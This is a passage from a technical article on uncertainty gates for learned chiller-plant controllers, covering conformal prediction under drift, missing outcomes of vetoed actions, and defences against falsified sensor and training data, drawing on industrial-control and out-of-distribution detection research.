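In all these tests, researchers labeled a case abnormal if they had injected a fault and normal if they had not, whether or not any harm resulted. Near-falls in RAPT's data therefore count as normal, and an alarm during one is scored as a false positive, even though a person standing next to the robot might want that warning. Changed footwear is one of the injected faults, so an alarm for it is scored as correct even if the robot keeps walking safely.

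The chiller examples in the first section included a familiar action that had become unsafe and an unfamiliar one that was harmless. Even a perfect novelty detector would misjudge such cases. In a hypothetical plant, a controller makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are in unfamiliar conditions and 20 would cause harm. Twelve of the harmful decisions are in unfamiliar conditions and eight are in familiar ones. A novelty detector with an AUROC of 1 rejects all 100 decisions in unfamiliar conditions. This results in 88 false vetoes and eight missed vetoes, and better novelty detection can't reduce either number.

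To measure false and missed vetoes, testers have to label each case by its outcome, such as whether the action would have broken a limit or left the fallback controller unable to recover. Zhang's critical states are closer to such labels than injected faults are, because they depend on the costs and violations that followed.

### From fast robots to slow plants

Both RAPT and ACTI score what the machine has already done, so they can trigger a handover, as the nuclear discrepancy checker does, but can't reject an action before it happens. On a robot, waiting for one more reading takes 20 milliseconds. On a plant with five-minute steps, ACTI's average delay of 11 steps would be 55 minutes, and its averaging window would cover 100 minutes. A shorter window would reduce the delay. At the middle severity, a one-step window cut it from 6.2 steps to 2.2 but lowered AUROC from 0.969 to 0.929. An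 operator could also take readings more often, though water temperatures change so slowly that readings a few seconds apart would add little information.

Collecting enough data is a bigger obstacle. RAPT's full training set for walking has about 1.2 million steps, which a simulated robot produces in six or seven hours of movement. A plant that records one step every five minutes would need more than 11 years to produce as many. A 2.3-minute calibration run contains many strides, but a chiller plant takes a year to go through one cycle of seasons. Engineers also cannot rerun the same day at a plant without the fault. For a matched comparison, they would need an accurate simulator, or they could pair hours with similar weather and load, as in the BCOOLER trials.

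Slow plants can tolerate a higher false-positive rate per decision because they make so few decisions. A false alarm also usually just switches the plant to a conventional controller that can run it indefinitely, whereas a false alarm on a humanoid robot may force it to fall over. The detectors' computing time is negligible in a five-minute cycle, since ACTI scores a transition in 1.7 microseconds and PEDM in 222.

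The forward-only check should be fairly easy to adapt. A plant that already forecasts temperatures can compare each forecast, given the chosen setpoints, with the next reading and measure the error relative to its usual size at that load and outdoor temperature. Ensemble disagreement can still be used to screen actions before they are applied.

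## Keeping the threshold valid as the plant changes

A gate's threshold is set from past records, whether the gate scores ensemble disagreement or forecast error, and the plant may have changed since those records were made. Suppose a model forecasts the peak water temperature of a chiller plant, and last year its errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5°F. A margin of 0.82°F above the forecast then covers 95% of peaks. Over the summer, scale builds up in the tubes, and the peaks become 0.5°F warmer on average than the model forecasts. If the margin stays the same, 26% of peaks will exceed it instead of 5%.

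### Drift in inputs and drift in outcomes

Let x be the plant's state together with the chosen action, and let y be what happens next. Covariate drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of states and actions. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the distribution of outcomes when the same action is taken in the same state. A heatwave causes mostly covariate drift, and scale in the tubes causes mostly concept drift.

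A novelty detector that scores only the inputs x can miss concept drift, because the weather, load and setpoints still look familiar. A check that compares forecasts with results can detect both kinds of drift, but only after the plant has acted.

| Change | State and action | Outcome of the same action | Novelty detector on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record heatwave | Unfamiliar | Much the same | Probably detects it |
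| New computer room in the building | Higher load, perhaps within the old range | Much the same | Detects it if the load leaves the old range |
| Scale in the chiller tubes | Familiar | Worse | May miss it |
| Recalibrated chiller sensor | Readings may shift a little | Different water temperature | Unreliable |

The controller also changes the data it learns from. Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues describe how BCOOLER improved its control policy directly on the real plant, with each day's actions becoming training data for the next day's networks. They wanted a controller cautious enough to work from old records and exploratory enough to produce informative new ones. As such a controller settles on certain settings, they make up more of the records and the errors there shrink. A threshold calculated from all the records then becomes less and less representative of the errors at settings the controller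 has stopped using.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. The engineer sets aside n records that the model did not train on and calculates an error for each. For an upper temperature limit, only forecasts that were too low matter, so a suitable error is

sᵢ = max(0, actual peak − forecast peak).

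The engineer then chooses a permitted miss rate α (unrelated to BCOOLER's multiplier of the same name), sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes as the margin q the error in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error.

The proof, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) set it out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, depends only on ranks. Add the next, still unknown error to the n old ones. If the n + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that its rank is k or lower is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Therefore

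P(actual peak ≤ forecast peak + q) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, because large errors produce a large margin. But a miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 errors, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For any one set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points. With 9,999 errors, the difference is about 0.2 points.

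Errors from a running plant are unlikely to be exchangeable. Fouling makes later errors larger than earlier ones, and errors close together in time are similar. BCOOLER made a 15-minute forecast every five minutes, so three successive forecasts covered some of the same weather, and a thousand such errors provide much less information than a thousand independent ones.

Some covariate drift can be corrected by reweighting the calibration errors. Gibbs and Candès describe earlier work that gives more weight to errors from situations that have become more common. In July, for example, an operator could give extra weight to errors from past hot days. This requires a good estimate of how much more common hot days have become. It also assumes that the same action in the same weather still has the same result, so it can't correct for scale in the tubes, which changes that result.

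Selection is a less obvious problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can fall far below the stated rate among cases that somebody selected because of their predictions. A controller that searches for the best forecast does exactly that. Suppose 20 candidates would all draw the same power, their forecast errors are independent, and each forecast has a 5% chance of being too low by more than the margin. A controller that picks the lowest forecast picks the largest error of the 20, and that error exceeds the margin with probability

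1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Neighbouring setpoints have similar errors, so the real figure would be lower but still above 5%. The same problem occurs at a temperature limit, where a harmful candidate passes only if its forecast is too low. The usual correction is to calculate the quantile only from cases that passed the same selection rule. On a plant, that means using the errors of actions the controller chose, and starting a new set of errors when the search changes.

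### Five safety filters on a simulated highway

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, November 2025) uses split conformal prediction to decide when a car should hand over to a safer controller. It tests one simulated task, in which the car has to overtake a vehicle while another comes towards it. The car's main controller holds a steady speed and does not respond to either vehicle.

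A neural network estimates a safety value V(x), based on how close the car would come to a collision or the road's edge if a second learned controller took over in state x. A positive value means the second controller should keep the car safe, so the states where V is positive are a learned estimate of the recoverable region.

To calibrate it, the team took 10,000 states, each from a different simulated run, so that no two were neighbouring moments of the same drive. From each state they ran the safe controller and calculated the value V* that it really achieved. The error was max(0, V − V*), the amount by which the network had overestimated safety, and q was its conformal quantile. The switching rule is

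keep the main controller if V(next state) − q > 0; otherwise use the safe controller.

The team trained five networks, each with its own safe controller and its own q. In the ensemble, the main controller stays in charge until all five lower bounds are zero or less. The car then follows the safe controller with the highest bound. The software chooses again at every step in the "multiple" version, but keeps its first choice until the danger has passed in the "single" version. The table gives the results with α = 0.06.

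| Controller | Margin q | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | – | 23 |
| Filter 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Filter 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Filter 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Filter 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Filter 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Ensemble, multiple | – | 2 |
| Ensemble, single | – | 3 |

Every filter was much safer than the main controller alone. Tabbara and colleagues write that the ensemble matched the best filter, but it had two violations in 50 runs and filter 3 had one. That difference is too small to show which is safer, and the ensemble's true violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The ensemble is useful in practice because nobody has to know beforehand that filter 2 is the bad one.

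The ensemble rule is also permissive, since one overoptimistic network can keep the main controller active. If each of the five bounds fails 6% of the time, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 30%, so the guarantee for a single filter doesn't apply to the ensemble.

Filter 2 had the widest margin and the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues think the wide margin made it hand over to its safe controller early, while the car was still far from the other vehicles, whereas that controller had trained mostly on states close to danger. Changing the threshold changed the situations the safe controller had to handle. Across all the filters, a lower α did not reliably reduce violations, though 50 runs are too few to show a steady trend. An early handover is less risky in a chiller plant because a conventional controller can run the plant in ordinary conditions.

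Because the new switching rule changes which states the car visits, the calibration states no longer represent them. Tabbara and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They fix the finished rule, run it N more times and count the k runs that fail. The chance that the next run is safe, averaged over possible sets of test runs, is at least

(N − k)/(N + 1).

With 50 runs and two failures, the bound is 48/51, or 94%. It applies only while new runs start from the same range of conditions. If each run takes a day, 50 runs take seven weeks, and the plant may have changed before they finish.

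### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès drop exchangeability and correct the margin as results come in. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working miss rate αₜ and updates it at every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of past errors.

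Take a target of 0.05, γ = 0.01 and a start at α₁ = 0.05. If the first peak exceeds the margin,

α₂ = 0.05 + 0.01 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.0405,

and the margin moves from the 95th percentile of past errors to the 95.95th. If the second peak stays inside,

α₃ = 0.0405 + 0.01 × (0.05 − 0) = 0.0410,

and the margin shrinks slightly, to the 95.9th percentile. One miss widens the margin as much as 19 successes narrow it.

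A larger γ reacts faster but makes the margin swing more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their tests, which included forecasts of share-price volatility with a 90% coverage target. They show results for four shares, picked from 12 because a fixed threshold clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage strayed from 90% by only about as much as chance would cause on all four, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But they measured coverage over two-year windows, which can average out a week of very poor coverage.

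The guarantee has the same character. After T steps, whatever the data, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

which is 96/T with the numbers above. At 288 decisions a day, this permits a miss rate of up to 38% on the first day. It takes 33 days for the bound to come within one percentage point of the target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly calls this a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction gives, because it covers only the average over the stream of data.

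That average may be a poor guide to the risk at a dangerous moment. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a valve fails and every forecast now misses by more than any error in the calibration records, which nobody updates. After six misses in a row, αₜ is −0.007. A negative value means an infinite margin, so the gate rejects everything and the fallback runs the plant. No error can exceed an infinite margin, so the method counts each of these steps as a success and αₜ slowly rises. After 75 minutes the gate accepts an action again. The forecast misses, and the gate closes for another 19 steps. From then on, one step in 20 is a miss, which exactly meets the 5% target even though the forecast misses for every action the gate accepts.

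Quiet periods cause the opposite problem. In a mild spring the forecasts are easy, and the method narrows the margin until about 5% of peaks exceed it again. The first hot day then starts with a margin tuned to mild weather. Selecting which intervals to use also makes the adaptive method less reliable. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) gives an electricity-price example in which someone uses the intervals only when the previous price was below a set level. The miss rate among those intervals then rises above the target.

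In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) applied the method to a safety filter much like the highway one. Their filter forecasts an action's safety value, calculates a new value after the next observation, and widens its margin if the forecast was too high. In two simulated driving tasks, they report fewer violations than with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions, but they describe the guarantee as soft.

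The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, the "observed" safety value comes largely from the same learned model, so the method can correct disagreements between the model's successive estimates but not an error they share. Second, the theorem limits violations only as a share of all steps. Huriot and colleagues also claim the same limit for the steps on which the main controller acts, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the valve example, misses are 5% of all steps but 100% of the steps under learned control.

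### From a drift alarm to a response

Adaptive conformal inference changes only the margin. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, March 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that chooses among several responses to drift. Drift2Act supervises a model that classifies images or text, and it does not control a physical plant.

The software checks a random sample of recent cases against the correct answers, known as labels, which arrive 50 steps late. If R̂ is the error rate among n checked cases, the upper bound on the error rate of the whole recent window is

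U = R̂ + √[ ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n ],

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The bound stays valid even if the software decides as it goes how many labels to request. To cover every time step at once, the method also makes δ smaller at each step.

Other monitors track changes in the inputs, the model's stated confidence and its calibration. The software uses these changes to estimate the probabilities of no drift, covariate drift, concept drift and drift limited to a subgroup of cases. It then chooses a response by comparing the expected benefit of each option with its cost.

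| Response | Cost in units | When available |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | U ≤ 20% |
| Request labels | 0.05 each | U ≤ 20% |
| Recalibrate the stated confidence | 0.2 | U ≤ 20% |
| Adapt the model to recent inputs, without labels | 1.0 | U ≤ 20% |
| Hand cases to a person or other fallback | 0.3 | At once if U > 20% |
| Return to an earlier model | 1.5 | After a handover, at most every 400 steps |
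| Retrain | 12.0 | After a handover, at most every 800 steps |

The expected benefits are estimated from simulated drift. For covariate drift, the estimate is 0.70 for adapting the model and 0.25 for requesting labels. For concept drift, it is 0.30 for adapting the model and 0.75 for requesting labels, because unlabelled inputs can't show that the right answers have changed.

Each data stream was limited to 3,000 labels. In the main test, a model was used to detect tumours in tissue images as the stream moved from one hospital's images to another's.

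| Method | Total cost | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

On two other image streams, the full system had one violation on the first and none on the second, compared with 11 and 8 without the bound. Cutting the label budget to 1,000 on the hospital stream led to two violations and lengthened recovery to 86 steps.

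These results are hard to reconcile with the published settings. The largest label request is 64, and with n = 64 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is 0.30. U would therefore be above 20% even if the model had made no mistakes, and the system would hand over permanently. Certification at 20% would require at least 173 labels, even with no model errors, and more once δ starts to shrink. Yet Lamaakal and colleagues report that the system intervened on only about 10% of the steps that were already safe. The reported total cost is 24.6 units, but the full budget of 3,000 labels would cost 150, so either the system used fewer than 500 labels or the total omits the cost of many labels. The error rate also excludes cases that the system handed over, and the main results don't include the number of those cases.

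Using this method in a plant would require several changes. The fallback would have to be a controller that can still recover the plant, because a boiler can't be left uncontrolled while a person reviews a case. Errors would have to be measured as violations of the plant's limits, and a permitted error rate of 20% would be far too high. With the same formula, certifying a rate below 1% would take about 136,000 outcomes with no violations, or more than 15 months at one decision every five minutes.

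The window would also have to be shorter. Drift2Act averages over 1,024 steps, or three and a half days at five minutes per step. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the average would take more than a day to pass 20%, even with every outcome measured. The lightweight adaptation step would be dangerous in a gate because it trains the model to be more confident about recent inputs, whether or not its predictions are correct. A similar step applied to an ensemble could reduce disagreement between its members in the conditions where the gate relies on that disagreement.

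The bound also depends on random sampling. A plant measures the result of every action it carries out, usually within minutes and at no extra cost, but it can't measure the results of actions that the gate blocked.

### The missing outcomes of rejected actions

If the gate rejects a setpoint of 50°F, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. The plant's records can therefore reveal unsafe actions that the gate allowed, but not safe actions that it blocked. A bad threshold can also persist because the plant collects no data on the actions the gate rejects as unfamiliar, so they remain unfamiliar.

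*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration can look perfect in such records and still be badly wrong. The paper distinguishes coverage for the actions taken from counterfactual coverage, which is how often each action's interval would have contained the outcome if that action had been taken every time. In one test, the rarest action had as little as a 0.1% chance of selection. Adaptive conformal inference had a 90% target, but its intervals for the worst-covered action contained only about 42% of outcomes. Average coverage over the actions taken can still meet the target because rare actions hardly affect it.

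Their remedy is to choose actions partly at random, with known probabilities, and give rare ones more weight. For action a, chosen with probability π(a), the update uses

Z(a) = err / π(a) if the plant carried out a, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the controller picks a certain action 2% of the time. In 1,000 decisions it picks that action 20 times, and four of the forecasts miss. Each miss is weighted by 1/0.02 = 50, so the estimated miss rate is 4 × 50/1,000 = 20%, the same as among the 20 trials. The weighting matters when the controller's choice depends on the weather or load, because it then corrects for the conditions in which the action was rarely chosen. The weighting also makes the updates less stable. With γ = 0.01, a single weighted miss would lower the working miss rate by 0.5, so the steps have to be much smaller and the margin adapts more slowly.

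A hard veto sets π(a), the probability of taking action a, to zero, and the method stops working. BCOOLER's exploration had this limitation because it drew only from candidates that had passed the filter. Qiao and colleagues also offer a version that corrects a model's estimate with observed outcomes, but it can't correct the estimate for an action the plant never tries.

Two other papers study conformal methods that receive only some of the outcomes. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) proves that an adaptive rule can meet a long-run success target with feedback only on the options it selected. That would help control the rate of missed vetoes, but the proof doesn't cover the options left out. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) tests a method when the chance of seeing an outcome depends on how hard it was to predict. Coverage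 stayed between 91.5% and 92.5% on three datasets, whether the visible outcomes were mostly easy or mostly hard. But on average half of all outcomes were visible, far more than a gate allows for the actions it vetoes.

An operator could relax the veto slightly by letting the software carry out one in ten of the actions that score just above the threshold. It would do this only when the plant is far from its limits, the action passes every hard constraint, and the fallback could still recover. If three rejected actions a day qualified, this would give about 110 trials a year. If none caused harm, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such actions are harmful under those conditions, and could consider raising the threshold there. The trials would not cover actions with much higher scores, which should probably remain untested.

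### Retraining, shadow operation and recalibration

Operators can update the model, the threshold or both. They can also run a new model in shadow mode, as *LC-Opt* proposed, so that it only logs its decisions while the existing controller runs the plant.

| Policy | What it corrects or tests | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Daily retraining | Forecasts, as new records accumulate | The threshold, unless someone recalculates it |
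| Shadow operation | The new gate's rejection rate, and forecasts for the actions carried out | Results of the different actions the new model would have chosen |
| Periodic recalibration | The size of the margin | Why the errors have grown |

Daily retraining keeps forecasts current but gives the gate a new set of networks each time. Zhang found that scores from separately trained ensembles were not comparable, so the old threshold may be wrong for the new networks even if the plant hasn't changed. An engineer would have to hold back recent records from each training run and recalculate the threshold from them. Training on all the data collected, as BCOOLER did, also slows the response to a sudden change.

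Shadow operation is good for finding out whether a gate rejects too many actions, because counting rejections requires only the scores. It is much weaker evidence that the accepted actions are safe. If the existing controller always holds the water at 44°F, a month of shadow operation tests the new model's forecasts only at 44°F.

Recalibration is quick and can happen often, but the threshold depends on which past errors are used. The last thousand errors cover three and a half days, so they reflect recent fouling but not last summer's conditions. A year of errors includes every season but mixes errors from before and after a repair. Grouping the errors by load and outdoor temperature, as the BCOOLER team did when comparing energy use, would separate the seasons. After a repair or a sensor replacement, the operator could discard the earlier errors and use a wide margin until enough new ones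 arrive.

BCOOLER's live tests were too short to show which policy works best over several years, and Rawat counts them as two field experiments, not a broad, durable rollout. The newer methods of Tabbara, Huriot, Lamaakal, Qiao and their colleagues have been tested in simulations and on recorded data, so their behaviour on a slowly ageing plant is still unknown.

Each of these updates can also make the system treat a fault as normal. Suppose fouling warms the water by 0.1°F a month relative to the forecast. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.3°F, and the operator resets the alarm threshold to their 99th percentile every month. By the end of each month, the alarm rate has risen from 1% to only 2.3%, and the next reset brings it back to 1%. After a year, the water is 1.2°F warmer than it should be, but no month has looked unusual. Daily retraining would hide the change even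 better, because the forecasts would adjust to the fouling.

A fixed reference solves much of this problem. The operator keeps a model and threshold from when engineers had inspected the plant, and runs them in shadow beside the updated ones. In the example, about 95% of readings would exceed the old threshold after a year. The updated model can keep running the plant while a technician finds out why. The reference would raise the same alarm after a harmless change, such as a new pump, so the technician has to inspect the equipment before anyone accepts the new readings as normal.

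## Whether an adversary can cause confident but harmful actions

An adversary who can falsify a plant's measurements or training data can cause harmful actions to receive low uncertainty scores and pass the gate, even if the computer that runs the gate hasn't been compromised. A better scoring method makes this harder but can't rule it out. But engineers can limit how much harm false data can do before an independent instrument reveals that the data is false.

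### Why false data can get a low score

Let x be the true state of the plant and x̃ the state the sensors report. The gate calculates a score s(x̃, u), but whether the action u does harm depends on x. The score measures how well x̃ and u fit the training data, and it has no term for the difference between x̃ and x.

Suppose a computer hall is at 29 °C but the controller receives a reading of 24 °C. The records contain thousands of hours at 24 °C, so all the networks predict that the plant can safely shut down a chiller. A correct reading of 29 °C might well have triggered the gate, because the hall has rarely been that hot.

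False training data have a similar effect. The networks all learn the same false relationship from their shared records, so their disagreement stays low. Comparing forecasts with results doesn't reveal the error if the falsified sensor also supplies the results.

A gate still restricts an adversary somewhat. Carelessly falsified data often break the patterns in the records, for example by showing a chiller under heavy load that draws no power, and such data should get a high score. That leaves the adversary with false data that look like normal operation, and the designer needs to know how much harm those can do.

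### A measure for attacks that nobody detects

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, developed a way to measure this. They studied detectors that forecast each sensor reading from a model of the plant and raise an alarm when the residual, the difference between forecast and reading, is too large. They assumed an adversary who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate against this adversary is zero by definition, so AUROC and similar measures are useless. They measured two other quantities instead:

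- the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time
- the expected time between false alarms, estimated as the length of a test without attacks divided by the number of alarms in it.

Lowering the threshold reduces the possible deviation but makes false alarms more frequent. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation at the same false alarm rate. A real adversary probably knows less than the one assumed here, so the measure gives an upper bound on the harm.

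The measure also showed which kind of test works better. A stateless test looks at one residual at a time, so an error just below the threshold can continue indefinitely. A stateful test accumulates residuals. The version that Urbina and colleagues used, CUSUM, keeps a running total

S[k+1] = max(0, S[k] + |r[k]| − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Here r[k] is the residual at step k, and δ is an allowance, slightly above the usual residual, that keeps the total near zero in normal operation. Suppose a temperature reading is wrong by 0.4 °C at every step. A stateless test with a threshold of 0.5 °C never detects this. With δ = 0.1 and τ = 2, the running total grows by 0.3 a step and passes the threshold at the seventh. An error smaller than δ can still persist, which is why an accurate model matters: it allows a smaller δ.

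Errors can also accumulate unnoticed without an adversary. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a test in which software skipped most of each camera image to save computing time, and used its own earlier outputs to choose what to skip. The robot's success rate fell from 100% to 68% when the software reused old image data and to 31% when it deleted that data, but checks on individual actions detected nothing. Regularly processing the full image raised the rate to 98%.

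### Tests at a water-treatment plant

Urbina and colleagues tested their measure on a room-sized plant that purifies real water in six stages. One stage controls acidity by switching an acid pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes, pipes and sensors.

In their first experiments, a simple model with a stateful test detected every attack they tried, but this was poor evidence of security because none of those attacks was adapted to the detector. Against the adaptive adversary, a linear model allowed the pH to fall below 5 in less than three minutes. The most detailed nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. The comparison covers only sensitive detector settings, which raised a false alarm at least every two minutes or so, more often than any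 operator would accept.

The results for a water tank were more encouraging. The plant normally stops filling the tank at 0.8 metres, and it overflows at 1.1 metres, so an adversary has to hide 0.3 metres of water. The model was a simple balance:

area × change in level = water in − water out.

With a stateless test, the team could prevent an overflow only by accepting many false alarms, but a stateful test prevented it at a threshold that caused one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms. It would mean eight or nine false alarms a day, which is tolerable if an alarm prompts someone to look at the tank but not if it shuts down the plant.

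The team also analysed recorded data from a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers. A model that used two closely correlated signals allowed less undetected deviation than a separate model for each signal, as long as the adversary could falsify only one signal.

The choice of controller also mattered in a simulation of an electricity grid. A controller that corrected accumulated error brought the grid back to 60 Hz after an attacker tampered with grid equipment, but it gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings because it calculated the error from those readings.

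### How a limit on setpoint changes bounds the harm

The same reasoning gives a defender a bound on harm that doesn't depend on the uncertainty score. Suppose a chiller plant supplies water at 7 °C, and false readings lead the learned controller to raise the setpoint as fast as it can. A simple device outside the learned controller limits the rise to r degrees a minute. A separate thermometer, on its own wiring, measures the water every T minutes and raises an alarm if it is more than D degrees warmer than the controller's reading. Staff then need another R minutes to restore the old setpoint. If the water follows the setpoint exactly and the false reading stays at 7 °C, the largest possible rise is

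D + r × (T + R).

The first term is the largest discrepancy that does not trigger the alarm. The second is how much the water can warm while the defenders wait for the next comparison and respond. With D = 0.5 °C and R = 10 minutes, the bounds are as follows.

| Largest rise in setpoint per five-minute step | Comparison every 30 minutes | Comparison every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 1.3 °C | 0.8 °C |
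| 0.5 °C | 4.5 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 1.0 °C | 8.5 °C | 3.5 °C |

If the device also refuses any setpoint above 9 °C, no entry can exceed 2 °C.

Choosing the tolerance D involves the trade-off that Urbina and colleagues measured. Suppose the two thermometers normally differ by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C and are compared every 30 minutes. A tolerance of 0.5 °C then causes about two false alarms a week. Raising it to 0.7 °C reduces false alarms to about four a year and raises the bound in the first row only from 1.3 °C to 1.5 °C, which seems worthwhile.

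A slow limit also delays useful changes. At 0.1 °C a step, lowering the setpoint by 3 °C would take two and a half hours, and the building might overheat in the meantime. The device should therefore limit how fast the setpoint rises more tightly than how fast it falls, with a fixed minimum temperature to stop the water from freezing.

The bound covers only harm that comes through the setpoint. If the adversary falsifies the sensor that the chiller uses to regulate its water temperature, the chiller will change that temperature while the setpoint stays at 7 °C. The separate thermometer can still reveal the change, but the setpoint limit does not slow it.

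### False data in the training records

A gate that updates itself gives an adversary another way to attack. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied novelty detectors that learn from their own decisions. One kind stores the most unusual recent inputs as examples of abnormal data and scores new inputs partly by their resemblance to those examples. When all recent inputs are normal, the detector still stores the most unusual ones. It then scores similar normal inputs as more abnormal and stores more of them.

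In tests on images, text and documents, even without an adversary, over 90% of the examples stored as "abnormal" were soon normal ones. The detectors' AUROC fell by 0.163 on average when abnormal inputs were rare and came in bursts. It fell by only 0.026 for detectors that instead stored the most normal-looking inputs, which is closer to what a plant does when it retrains on accepted actions.

Balachandran's remedy is to judge every new example against a frozen set of reference data. The share of wrongly stored examples then never exceeded 11.1%, and a proven limit holds even if an adversary chooses the false data. The remedy prevents damage but doesn't make the detector any better than one that never updates, and it depends on a reference set free of false data. For a plant, protection against an adversary is another reason to keep a fixed reference, besides the risk of learning a fault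 as normal.

Balachandran also proves that some false data can't be told apart from harmless drift. Suppose a detector may flag at most 10% of normal data, and an adversary makes 5% of the incoming data resemble the most unusual 10% of normal data. That unusual region now holds

0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14.5%

of everything that arrives. The same readings could also come from a plant that has simply drifted, with no false data at all. To respect its limit in that case, the detector can flag only 10 of the 14.5 percentage points. It has no means of choosing the false ones, so it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of them. In general, with a permitted false-positive rate α and a share π of false data, the ceiling is

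α / [π + α(1 − π)].

Plant operators would want far fewer false alarms than this. At α = 1%, with the same 5% of false data, the ceiling falls to 17%.

The ceiling applies to the worst case, in which false data exactly imitate rare but normal data, and to detectors that never receive confirmation of which readings were true. An operator can get around it by sending a technician to check the readings with a thermometer.

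### Making the scores harder to deceive

Other researchers try to make the score itself robust to altered inputs. Most of this work concerns images. Earlier studies have found that many leading novelty detectors are vulnerable to deliberately altered images.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe a defence called ROSS that needs no retraining. It makes 25 copies of an input with random noise added, scores each copy, and uses the median and spread of the scores. An attacker can't easily shift the median with an alteration that works only at one exact point. The spread helps because scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more under noise. The table gives the AUROC of one detector, with and without ROSS, when the team altered unfamiliar images to look familiar. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of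 small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

| Largest change to a pixel, as a share of its range | CIFAR-10, without and with ROSS | CIFAR-100, without and with ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.70 → 0.81 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| 1.6% | 0.44 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.58 |
| 3.1% | 0.18 → 0.59 | 0.11 → 0.45 |

The improvement is large, but the results in the last row are still too poor for a gate. An AUROC of 0.59 is barely better than guessing, and 0.45 is worse than guessing. The alterations in these tests targeted the original score, not the version with ROSS, so an adversary who knew about the defence might degrade detection further.

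Training can also help, but only if it covers novelty detection itself. *HALO* (2025) uses a small two-category example to show that training a classifier to resist altered inputs doesn't make its novelty detection resistant. The training also has to include altered versions of both familiar and unfamiliar examples. By analogy, evidence that a plant's forecasts are robust would not show that its uncertainty score is robust.

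These image defences assume the adversary changes every pixel by a tiny amount. A plant has far fewer inputs, and an adversary who controls a sensor can make it report any plausible value. Adding random noise of a fraction of a degree would hardly change the score of a reading that is wrong by five degrees.

ROSS has no formal guarantee, but a simple one is possible for a gate. Suppose a filter forecasts a peak water temperature, including its uncertainty margin, of v(x̃). If an engineer can prove that v changes by at most L for each degree of error in a reading, and the reading is false by at most ε, then

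v(x) ≤ v(x̃) + Lε.

With L = 0.4 and ε = 2 °C, tightening the temperature limit by 0.8 °C ensures that the filter never accepts an action it would have rejected under the original limit with untampered readings. But neural networks can be so sensitive that the provable L is too large to use, and the filter could be wrong even with untampered readings. The operator also needs a way to enforce ε, such as an independent measurement. For outdoor temperature, the operator could compare the plant's sensor with a nearby weather station and ignore the sensor when the two differ by more than 2 °C.

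### Safeguards that fail together

A plant may have six safeguards that all depend on one thermometer. To find out how much protection they add, an engineer can list which safeguards would still work under each false reading or model error.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | When it fails with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | Its own instrument, wiring and calibration | Both signals pass through the same falsified network |
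| Physical balance check | Several meters and a law of physics | The adversary can falsify all the meters consistently |
| Limit on setpoint changes | The previous command and a clock | The harm doesn't pass through the setpoint |
| Hard constraint on a command | The command itself | The limit is wrong for current conditions |
| Hard constraint on a plant state | A measurement or forecast of that state | It uses the same sensor or model |
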